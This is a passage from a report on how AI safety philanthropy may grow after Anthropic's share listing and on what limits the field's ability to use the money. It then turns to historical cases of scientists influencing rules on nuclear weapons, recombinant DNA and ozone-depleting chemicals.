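Some of the limits on selling shares also apply to giving them away. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for most of theirs, as Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* also reports, though Canelakes notes that some could be released around the 180-day mark. Safety organisations are therefore unlikely to receive large gifts from employees before mid-2027,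 or most of the founders' money before 2028.

The money could take much longer to arrive if donors use donor-advised funds. These are charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

### How little is reserved for AI safety

The Public Benefit Fund's stated purposes are broad. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* lists donations to non-profits, direct payments to particular populations and efforts to deal with AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic has promised $200 million for the efforts on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in non-profits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. It hasn't announced a comparable sum for AI safety from the fund, or a timetable for spending.

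The fund also can't use its shares for lobbying or political giving, which rules out some AI governance work. Anthropic pays for some of that work separately and has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Employees are the most promising source of new money for the field. According to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism. But effective altruism also supports global health and animal welfare, and charities in both areas are already preparing for the money. At least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, an American savings scheme for children.

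### Ransohoff's estimate for all causes

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known forecast of AI philanthropy in a May 2026 essay. She estimated that the new wealth would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets and at least $37 billion a year in giving to all causes. The $37 billion is based on donors giving away 10% of the assets each year.

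Alexander Berger and Rob Reich examined these assumptions in Asterisk's July discussion, *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, thought $400 billion in assets and a 10% payout were reasonable, but stressed that the assets depend on two volatile companies. He also noted that $40 billion a year would add less than 10% to American charitable giving. That is still about five times what the Gates Foundation spends, and somebody would have to build the organisations to handle it.

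Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, thought the estimate could be far too high, because wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, even when they publicly promised more. At that rate, $370 billion would yield about $4 billion to $6 billion a year. This is a little pessimistic, because Reich's percentages are based on wealthy people's total wealth, whereas Ransohoff counted only what donors have already set aside for charity. But many of the pledges aren't binding, and donors who do set money aside may leave it in an account.

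Berger and Reich disagreed about how serious a problem donor-advised funds are. Berger believed that the funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average, compared with the 5% typical of private foundations. Reich replied that some donors leave their money untouched for decades despite the high average, and that newly rich employees with demanding jobs will be tempted to do the same.

He also gave a reason to expect faster giving. Some people at AI companies think much more capable systems will transform the economy within about ten years. If they act on that belief, they should spend while charity can still influence the transition, instead of building foundations to last forever.

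The listing has already made Ransohoff's asset figure out of date. Anthropic's pledges, valued at the listing price, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake add up to about $470 billion, so a 10% payout would now be $47 billion a year. AI safety's share could be a tenth of the total or much less.

### Chuzeville's estimate for AI safety

Pierre Chuzeville (2026) tried to estimate that share in *AI safety philanthropic capital*. He starts with the assets, then estimates how much donors can turn into cash, how much of the cash they will pay out each year, and how much of the payout will go to AI safety, strictly defined. In his main scenario, the field's funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays roughly level until 2035.

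In the model, the field could responsibly use only an estimated $0.92 billion in 2028, which leaves nearly $6 billion unused. Unused money builds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032, and the field can't use a full year's funding until 2033. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and has invited readers to criticise it.

His starting point is too low. His model's figure for AI safety funding in 2025 is $0.22 billion, less than half of the $566 million that the main funders gave. The 2027 figure of $0.41 billion also looks too low, since Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A strict definition of AI safety could explain some of the difference, but probably not that much.

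These errors exaggerate the jump in 2028. They make it look like a 17-fold increase in one year, from $0.41 billion to $6.84 billion. The increase from the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 would be less than fourfold over two years. For comparison, private giving to AI safety has more than tripled in one year.

The estimate of new money is also out of date, but its errors go in both directions. Chuzeville valued the founders' pledges at $78.3 billion. Using $112 billion instead raises their yearly contribution to AI safety from $3.7 billion to $5.3 billion. His main result leaves out employees' gifts, and Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund three months after he published.

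On the other hand, he expects founders to be remarkably generous to AI safety. In the model, they give the field 4.7% of their pledged wealth every year, which would be nearly half of their giving if they paid out 10% a year. The OpenAI Foundation would give the field 1.4% of its assets a year. Berger suspects that the foundation will eventually have to pay out 5% a year, the usual rule for private foundations. If it gave a quarter of that to AI safety, roughly the share that Manifund's estimate for 2026 implies, the field would receive $2.8 billion a year, close to Chuzeville's figure of $3.2 billion.

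A cautious scenario produces far less, about $1 billion a year from the three sources at the listing price. It assumes that the founders give away 1.5% of their pledged shares each year and direct a quarter of that to AI safety, that employees' accounts pay out 5% a year and direct a tenth of that to the field, and that the OpenAI Foundation continues at its estimated 2026 level. A generous scenario produces about $10 billion a year. It uses Chuzeville's rates for the founders and the foundation, and assumes that employees' accounts pay out 10% a year, a quarter of it to AI safety. The range is wide because nobody knows what the founders will support.

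The estimate of how much the field can use depends on the same low baseline. Chuzeville thinks the field could responsibly spend 4.2 times its 2025 funding by 2028. That is $0.92 billion using the low baseline, but about $2.4 billion if 2025 funding was $566 million. Organisations probably already have $1 billion to $1.5 billion to spend in 2026, although nobody has shown that they are using all of it well.

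How long money would go unspent depends mostly on how fast the field's capacity to use it grows. Chuzeville's figures imply growth of about 49% a year after 2028. At that rate, a field that could use $2.4 billion in 2028 could use $6.84 billion by 2031, and the unused money would peak at about $9 billion. If capacity grew by only 25% a year, which is closer to the growth rate of the field's workforce, it would not reach $6.84 billion until 2033, and about $15 billion would build up.

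### What limits the use of money

AI safety probably has no more than a few dozen experienced grantmakers to decide where the money goes. In May 2026, a senior member of Coefficient Giving's AI team expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At those rates, distributing $6.84 billion a year would take about 70 to 230 grantmakers.

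Coefficient Giving has found it hard to hire grantmakers. Its hiring rounds often end with fewer recruits than planned, and it extended one deadline because too few people had applied. It can train recent graduates, but each needs an experienced manager. Without enough staff, money that could have paid for research usually goes unspent for another year.

A writer who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this puzzling. He could name five established organisations that could each use another $10 million, and the fund distributes millions of dollars using temporary evaluators who work for a month or two. If that method works, Coefficient Giving could copy it.

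The reply was that the two funders do different kinds of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications, while Coefficient Giving increasingly plans new projects and recruits people to lead them, which takes far more staff time per dollar. Established groups may also have unfilled budgets because they want other donors, because the work they'd do with more money wouldn't meet Coefficient Giving's standard, or because nobody has had time to review them.

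Both sides could be right. Funders may need only temporary evaluators to give proven organisations another $50 million or $100 million, but most technical groups are tiny, and there aren't enough proven ones to take billions.

The number of researchers is a tighter limit. At McAleese's $600,000 per person, $6.84 billion would pay for 11,400 researchers, about four to six times the size of the whole field. Fellowships can produce thousands of newcomers, but they need supervisors, and becoming a good supervisor takes years. The quality of a group's research may fall if it hires people faster than it can train them.

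Rapid growth can also attract people who rename their existing projects to qualify for grants, as some scientists did during the nanotechnology boom. The funding would then look well used even though the amount of safety research had hardly changed.

Even a simple charity has to prepare for new money. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, but recipients need mobile phones to receive it, so the charity has had to raise investment for a larger supply of phones before new donations arrive. AI safety needs experienced managers in the same way, and they take longer to train than phones take to supply.

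### Ways to use more money

The simplest response is to make larger grants. A $160 million grant doesn't take 160 times as much work to assess as a $1 million one, and Coefficient Giving now makes grants of that size and approves them faster. This solves the grantmakers' problem, but recipients then have the harder problem of using the money. Redwood Research had ten people in McAleese's count and is now receiving more than $35 million a year, or more than $3.5 million per person. It must either hire many more people or spend heavily on something other than salaries.

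Computing is the most obvious way to spend more money without hiring more people. If 3,000 people each used $1 million of computing a year, they would spend $3 billion. Some safety research needs a lot of computing, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Other work, such as drafting policy or proving theorems, needs very little. Researchers also need good ideas, which a bigger budget will not give them.

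AI systems that carry out safety research could raise the limit much further. Donors could then get more research by paying for computing, without waiting years for people to train. The results would still need checking. If a researcher takes a day to check one finding, a thousand AI systems that each produce a finding a day would need a thousand researchers to check their work, unless software can do most of the checking. Automated research should therefore help most where success is easy to measure, such as in finding inputs that make a model misbehave, and least where people disagree about what counts as success, as they do on some of the field's most important questions.

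Donors can also hold some money back until the field grows. If returns are logarithmic, this could achieve more, because an extra dollar at $6.84 billion a year does only about a quarter as much good as one at $1.85 billion. But waiting makes little sense if the most important decisions about AI come in the next few years, and it is risky if the money stays in Anthropic shares. A donor who expects to need $100 million in 2030 would do better to sell when the lock-up ends and hold less volatile assets.

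### Money from the companies under examination

If these forecasts are roughly right, most of AI safety's money will soon come from the shares of two companies the field is supposed to examine. All the new money in Chuzeville's main result comes from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. An evaluator who reports that a new Claude model is dangerous could lower the value of the shares that would fund later evaluations. If a new law delayed Anthropic's products and its stock fell by 10% from the listing price, the pledges in the table would lose about $25 billion, more than 13 times what the main funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

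Even without any threat from a donor, a small organisation that gets most of its income from Anthropic employees may choose a less awkward research question, or criticise OpenAI more readily than Anthropic. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because there is no record of the studies that nobody proposed. Researchers whose work is unaffected could still lose credibility with a parliament or court that knows who pays them.

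Reich objects that large-scale philanthropy uses private assets for public influence, which in a democracy deserves scrutiny instead of gratitude. This objection applies especially strongly here. He thinks donors can legitimately pay for long-term experiments but should then seek public approval to expand the ones that work. Berger starts from people's freedom to pursue their own idea of the good, and sees large gifts as an extension of small ones. He adds that some people who could benefit from philanthropy, such as the poor in other countries, have no vote in American elections.

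Berger's defence is stronger for malaria vaccines than for AI safety. A software billionaire who pays for vaccines has little to gain from the results, but Anthropic's founders may pay for research that helps determine which rules their own company must follow.

Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company's gifts appear in its accounts as a large non-cash expense. Anthropic leaves this expense out of its adjusted profit, but each share it gives away still reduces the other owners' stake. Investors could therefore press the board to make the match less generous for future pledges, or not to enlarge the Public Benefit Fund.

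Some funders have tried to avoid profiting from AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved their stake to a non-profit last year so that they wouldn't profit personally. They haven't named the non-profit, and what it can give away presumably still depends on Anthropic's success. Coefficient Giving's default is to donate its own AI shares to a malaria charity. This protects its staff's judgement, but not the judgement of a safety group that takes money directly from Anthropic's employees.

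If every funder refused money from the major AI companies and their employees, as Astralis does, the field would be more independent but would give up the donors who seem most interested in it. Employees' pledges and the company match are worth about $66 billion at the listing price, and a tenth of 1% of that would cover two-thirds of Astralis's planned budget for 2026.

Donors from the companies can reduce the conflict by selling their shares before giving, so that the recipient's budget doesn't rise and fall with the stock. They can also make binding multi-year gifts and let a fund with no ties to the company choose the recipients. This would work less well for the Public Benefit Fund, because Anthropic owns it. The company hasn't yet explained who will decide where the fund's money goes.

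Having several unrelated donors also helps. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, says effective altruists learned from FTX's collapse not to depend too heavily on any one funder. He expects mid-sized donors to play a large part in the new giving. A charity would be less likely to offend a thousand Anthropic employees with different opinions all at once than to offend a single billionaire, though the employees would all still own the same stock.

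## How have small groups of scientists shaped the rules for dangerous technologies?

Small groups of scientists have helped write the rules for nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but they have rarely prevailed against a government or an industry that was sure of what it wanted. In 1974, a letter from 11 biologists halted two kinds of genetic experiment around the world. In 1945, 70 scientists from the atomic bomb project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly announced surrender terms, but he probably never saw the petition.

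### How experts influence governments

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known explanation of why experts sometimes succeed. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal's special issue, Haas (1992) uses the term *epistemic community* for a network of professionals with recognised expertise on a problem that governments face. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and policy aims. They needn't be natural scientists. The communities in the special issue were fairly small.

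A lobby may also share values and policy aims, but Haas expected the members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. A whole profession usually doesn't qualify either, because its members want different things. For example, Keynesian economists might be an epistemic community, but economists in general are not.

When a problem is new and technical, politicians may not know which policy would serve even their own interests, and it often takes a crisis to make them admit this. They then turn to specialists, who explain the causes and can rule out some options before anyone votes. Agreement among the experts matters because officials tend to settle the question on political grounds when experts split into factions. To keep their influence after the crisis, experts also need official posts, such as those in ministries, regulators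 and international secretariats.

Haas didn't think experts could overrule powerful states. In the special issue, a study of the economists who planned the post-war monetary system found that expert agreement mattered only on questions removed from everyday politics. Expert agreement can also work against a treaty. In talks on stabilising commodity prices, the experts concluded that cooperation would not benefit everyone, and the talks collapsed.

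*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) summarises the conditions that later researchers added to the list. Experts have more influence when they shape the early debate instead of the final decision, when their rivals are less united, and when the problem concerns nature and there is respected quantitative data on it. Critics reply that this literature exaggerates how easily experts reach decision-makers, and that experts who succeed often bargain and build coalitions like anyone else. Some experts may also be serving their careers or their countries.

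Another problem is that most studies examine a single success, and one researcher whom Cross discusses deliberately chose an easy test case. Haas recommended comparing countries where a group was active with countries where it wasn't, and looking at policy before and after. This is difficult with nuclear weapons because only a few countries had them and much of the record is still secret.

### Szilard's secrecy campaign

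Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If a neutron could split an atom and release more than one new neutron, each of those could split another atom, and the energy released would grow extremely fast. Katja Grace studied Szilard's case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to see whether it held lessons for AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents her conclusions, which nobody had independently checked.

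Szilard secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934. Grace couldn't determine whether he meant to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but the patent did neither. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, parts of its physics were also wrong.

Szilard's next attempt went better for a while. After German chemists split uranium in late 1938, he and a few colleagues asked other physicists not to publish results that might help someone build a bomb. Many agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris still published a paper on how many neutrons fission releases. Grace concludes that the paper prompted several powers to start weapons programmes. A pact of this kind fails if one capable laboratory stays out, and Joliot-Curie had good scientific reasons to want credit for an important measurement.

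Szilard's efforts still seem to have encouraged later secrecy, and Grace thinks they probably slowed the German project somewhat. The effect may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind the Americans for other reasons.

Szilard also persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about the bomb in a letter dated 2 August 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. If so, the most important thing Szilard did was to help start the programme whose product he later tried to restrain. Grace is more doubtful, because although Roosevelt responded by setting up an advisory committee on uranium, she found little sign that the committee caused the later acceleration. If she is right, Szilard's most famous success made much less difference than people suppose.

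### The campaign against using the bomb

By 1945 Szilard was the chief physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory. That June, he and six colleagues wrote the Franck Report, named after their committee's chairman, James Franck. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island.

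The government asked four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, whether a demonstration could end the war. They replied that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end it, and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Szilard then organised his petition in July. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held on to it until it was too late to matter. According to Physics Today, Groves had once wanted to imprison Szilard as a security risk, but the Secretary of War stopped him.

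All three of Haas's conditions were missing. The government was fairly sure what it wanted, since it had spent about $2 billion on a weapon that might end the war. The dissenters could reach the government only through Groves. They also didn't speak for all their colleagues. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, 46% chose the most popular option, a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. That wording was vague enough to include an attack on a military target.

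### Civilian control and the arms race

The same scientists had far more influence a few months later. After Hiroshima, few people in Congress understood atomic energy, and the physicists were the obvious people to ask. In October 1945, the War Department backed a bill that would have allowed serving officers to run a new atomic energy commission and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed a federation that soon had about 3,000 members, and sent representatives to Washington to brief senators and journalists.

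Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It gave control to five civilian commissioners. The scientists had helped stop the first bill, but Truman's budget officials also opposed it because it gave the president too little power over the commission, and Truman came to support civilian control. The new law kept much of the secrecy the scientists had objected to, and the commission went on to build bombs in large numbers.

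The attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control failed. In early 1946, Oppenheimer and four other consultants helped the State Department draft a plan under which an international authority would own the world's dangerous nuclear materials. Most atomic scientists supported the idea, and the bomb's effect on cities was already clear. But the American version presented to the United Nations would have let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in 1949.

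Official access didn't help Oppenheimer much in the next dispute either. In October 1949, he chaired a meeting of the commission's main scientific advisers, who unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Other physicists, notably Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, lobbied for one. Truman approved the work three months later. The world had around 70,000 nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s. The number then fell steeply, but Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, observed that it is now rising for the first time since the end of the Cold War.

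Szilard predicted the arms race before the first bomb was tested, but he could not prevent it, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be confident that the other would stop.

### Pugwash and the test ban

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the nuclear danger. The Pugwash conferences that followed gave American and Soviet scientists a rare chance to talk to one another and then brief their own governments. Diplomats call such unofficial talks second-track diplomacy.

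*Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes a 1972 Soviet memo in which Mikhail Millionshchikov listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty on missile defence. The memo is useful because it records what a Soviet insider told his colleagues in private. But Millionshchikov led the Soviet Pugwash group and was reporting to the Academy of Sciences on its first 15 years, so he had good reason to overstate its influence.

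It is hard to separate the scientists' contribution to the test ban from other causes. Khrushchev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1958, and Eisenhower stopped American ones five months later. The American Institute of Physics says this pause helped lead to the treaty. One of the main remaining disputes was how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake without letting foreign inspectors in. In 1962, Pugwash participants suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations, and Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy. The two sides still couldn't agree on inspections, so in 1963 they banned every kind of test except underground ones.

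The best-documented Pugwash proposal addressed underground testing, which the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not ban. The scientists had probably made agreement easier by keeping technical discussions alive, but the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened the American and Soviet leaders, and parents were worried about radioactive fallout in their children's milk. The treaty dealt with the fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests.

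### The 1972 missile defence treaty

Experts have a stronger claim to have shaped the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each superpower's defences against the other's missiles. The treaty rested on the counterintuitive idea that both countries could be safer if neither could protect its cities. If one country builds a defence, its rival will build more missiles to overcome it. A country that believes it can survive retaliation may also be more willing to attack first.

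*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces this reasoning to a community of American scientists and strategists. The American government adopted their ideas as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. According to Evangelista's slides, Thomas Schelling, Jerome Wiesner, McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger all attended a Harvard and MIT seminar on arms control around 1960. A year later, Wiesner and Bundy were advising President Kennedy in the White House. Kissinger became Nixon's national security adviser and helped negotiate the treaty.

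The change in Soviet thinking is the best evidence that ideas mattered. In 1967, Soviet prime minister Alexei Kosygin rejected the American argument and told President Johnson that defence was moral. Five years later, his government signed a treaty based on the opposite view. Soviet scientists had been hearing the argument from Americans at Pugwash since at least 1964.

Factors other than scientists' influence may also explain the treaty. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons, which made equal limits acceptable to both. Evangelista also points to the cost of the arms race and Soviet memories of the Second World War. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because its supporters could use it for different purposes. Some wanted disarmament, some wanted stability, and others hoped to gain an advantage over the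 Soviet Union. Missile defences were also expensive and might not have worked.

These interests explain fairly well why both governments wanted a deal, but less well why it restricted defences so tightly, which would have seemed perverse to most politicians ten years earlier. Adler's experts probably influenced the treaty's terms more than the decision to sign it. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

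Evangelista found that American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention, while Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave a few of them privileged access, so one well-placed Soviet adviser could change a great deal. The physicist Evgenii Velikhov, for example, accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Gorbachev's first nuclear arms control initiative was a halt to Soviet tests.

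Opinions on Pugwash as a whole remain divided. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* argues that Pugwash was important, though many observers think such activists had a negligible influence. A *Physics Today* review of the book found his case powerful, even though officials on both sides tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs". *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) says Pugwash arguably improved the climate of opinion and may also have affected policy directly. It also notes that some critics saw Pugwash's members as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. The question is unlikely to be settled soon, because Pugwash worked through private conversations and many of the relevant documents are still classified.

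### Recombinant DNA

Biologists had much more control over their own technology. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

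In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in leading journals. They asked colleagues everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next.

They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and the use of weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, so that an accidental release would be less likely to spread. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

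Several things made this restraint possible. Relatively few laboratories had the skills and enzymes to do the work, and their leaders knew one another. Most American researchers depended on NIH grants, so they would have to follow whatever rules the agency adopted. The pause lasted only about seven months, and nobody had yet built a business on the technique. Genentech, the first big company to do so, was founded in 1976. Because everyone stopped at once, scientists who waited didn't risk a rival publishing first. Szilard could not offer physicists that assurance after Joliot-Curie refused.

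What the restraint achieved is less clear. Grace also studied Asilomar, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) on that study concludes that the dangers that prompted the meeting turned out to be "effectively nonexistent". Experts still disagree about whether the scientists could have known this at the time. NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years. There was probably no disaster for the conference to prevent, though it did appear to improve general laboratory safety.

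The Asilomar conference may also have prevented laws. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, but none passed. Grace thinks the conference plausibly averted regulation and left scientists on better terms with the public, but she doesn't say whether society benefited. A biologist might call this responsible self-government, though a critic could reply that scientists wrote their own rules to avoid stricter ones.

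The critics mainly objected to who attended and what they discussed. The organisers invited a few lawyers and journalists but nobody to represent laboratory technicians or the people who lived near the laboratories. They left biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda to concentrate on accidents. By setting the agenda, they decided which questions counted as part of the problem. Haas thought experts could gain this power by defining the options, and he acknowledged the worry that relying on specialists this way can weaken democracy.

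Some of the people left out soon objected. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT and set up a review board of ordinary residents. The board recommended letting the research continue with slightly stricter precautions than NIH required, although many scientists had feared that public involvement would lead to a ban.

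Leaving out weapons had more serious consequences. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret biological weapons programme that would use the new techniques. Nothing agreed at Asilomar applied to it, and a voluntary code among academics could not have stopped it. The NIH guidelines didn't even bind American companies, which followed them voluntarily.

### The ozone layer

The ozone case began in June 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they slowly rise to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in another reaction, and can then react with more ozone. A single chlorine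 atom may destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer.

The two chemists publicly called for an end to CFC emissions. Industry scientists attacked their calculation, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Even so, many American consumers stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and the United States banned nearly all such sprays in 1978. Manufacturers had cheap alternatives to CFCs.

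Then progress stalled. Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change, and the predicted damage kept shrinking. America's National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate was 2% to 4%.

In May 1985, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this. Governments had already been negotiating for years about protecting the ozone layer, and in September 1987 two dozen of them signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone loss. Later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

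Haas thinks an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials framed the issue and identified which policies governments should adopt. By then the group had grown well beyond two people. An international assessment of the ozone layer, published around the time of the Antarctic discovery with contributions from about 150 scientists, gave negotiators from different countries the same starting point.

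The rival explanation focuses on DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs but earned only about 2% of its revenue from them. The company had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded, because nobody would have bought substitutes that cost several times as much as CFCs. In 1986, it supported an international limit. On this account, DuPont feared that the United States would otherwise act alone and leave European competitors free to sell CFCs. A treaty would bind those competitors too, and would create a market for expensive replacements in which DuPont had a head start.

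DuPont's interests explain why American industry didn't fight the treaty harder, but the timing suggests they weren't the main cause of the treaty. In 1986 the company wanted a limit on CFC growth, well short of the cut that governments agreed to a year later. It didn't promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, days after a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. As further evidence, Haas mentions that atmospheric scientists employed by industry stuck to their findings even when these hurt their company's immediate economic interests.

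The two explanations are also compatible. DuPont had no reason to want a market for substitutes until scientists made regulation likely. Comparing countries, as Haas recommends, suggests that both science and business mattered. British and French officials had access to the same research as the Americans, but their chemical companies had less to gain from new rules, and both governments resisted deep cuts for longer.

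### The cases compared

The table compares eight attempts to restrict these technologies. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Attempt | Agreement among experts | Cost to industry | Visible harm | Access to decision-makers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing use of the bomb, 1945 | Low | Low | None yet | Poor | Failed |
| Civilian control, 1946 | High | Low | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Good | Largely succeeded |
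| International control, 1946 | High | Low | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Good in Washington only | Failed |
| Stopping the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Mixed | Low | None yet | Good | Failed |
| Test ban, 1963 | Mixed | Low | Fallout | Good | Partly succeeded |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Mixed | Moderate | None | Very good | Succeeded until 2002 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | High on a pause | Very low | None | Very good | Succeeded |
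| CFCs, 1974–87 | High by 1987 | Moderate | Antarctic ozone hole | Good | Succeeded |

Eight attempts involving three technologies can't prove much, and all eight are famous, which probably makes scientists look more influential than they usually are. Ord (2022), who studied the atomic bomb at the Future of Humanity Institute, advises against treating its history as a map for other technologies. He compares that history to a traveller's account of a nearby land, which can still warn of dangers. The cases still suggest something about each of the four conditions.

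**Agreement among experts** helps, but it doesn't have to be complete. Biologists disagreed about how dangerous recombinant DNA was and still agreed to pause. Adler describes the arms control community as several factions that agreed on enough to unite against their rivals. Agreement on the next step seems to matter more than agreement on the size of the danger. The failure of international control shows that even agreement on the next step is not enough when two hostile governments have to accept the plan.

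**Low costs to industry** probably made the ozone and recombinant DNA cases much easier than most. Academic biologists lost a few months of work, and DuPont could replace a small part of its business with a more expensive product. AI companies have far more at stake because they are spending so much on data centres, and AI models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Rules that made customers choose a safer model over a dangerous one might create a market like the one for CFC substitutes, but a rule that stopped companies from selling their best models would not. The nuclear cases show that low commercial costs don't help much if a government thinks its security is at risk.

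Visible harm seems to matter most when a rule is expensive. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans based on a theory, because alternatives were cheap. Limits on refrigerants, which were harder to replace, came only after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. Biologists' restrictions also cost little enough to adopt before anyone was hurt. But harm can push policy in the wrong direction. Hiroshima convinced many Americans that atomic energy needed civilian control, but it also led Stalin to build a bomb as fast as possible.

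**Access to decision-makers** is the clearest difference between the Franck Report and the ABM Treaty. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Linkpost* describes Adler's scientists and strategists as similar in many ways to the effective altruism community. The similarity is encouraging only if effective altruists can also get into government, since several of Adler's experts held senior posts when the decisions were made. Access also does not guarantee restraint. The four physicists the government consulted in 1945 supported military use of the bomb. After one of them, Oppenheimer, opposed the hydrogen bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission took away his security clearance.

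## Why did some small research fields grow while others stayed marginal?

In the best-known cases, small research fields grew because a few committed people had already developed ideas and trained colleagues when something outside their control, such as a new kind of chip or an economic crisis, made those ideas useful. Cryonics and Eric Drexler's version of nanotechnology also had patient supporters and private money but gained much less from them. Historians rarely write about fields that failed early, so nobody knows how often the same approach fails.

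The scientists who campaigned over nuclear weapons and the ozone layer mostly belonged to established fields. AI safety is more like the groups in this section, which had to build a field while most experts ignored or doubted them.

### Muehlhauser's case studies

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how funders can help a young field grow, largely because it was trying to grow research on risks from advanced AI. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), written for Open Philanthropy, covers eight cases: bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, American geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. Muehlhauser chose cases that resembled AI risk research as of mid-2016 and had useful written histories.

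He read or skimmed more than 50 books, but studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly. Until the 1960s, Americans assumed that doctors were the authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants and research scandals then raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on, and their professional body left such matters to each doctor's conscience. Theologians and philosophers took up these questions instead. Foundations and a federal agency spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on research centres, fellowships and a journal by the end of the 1970s.

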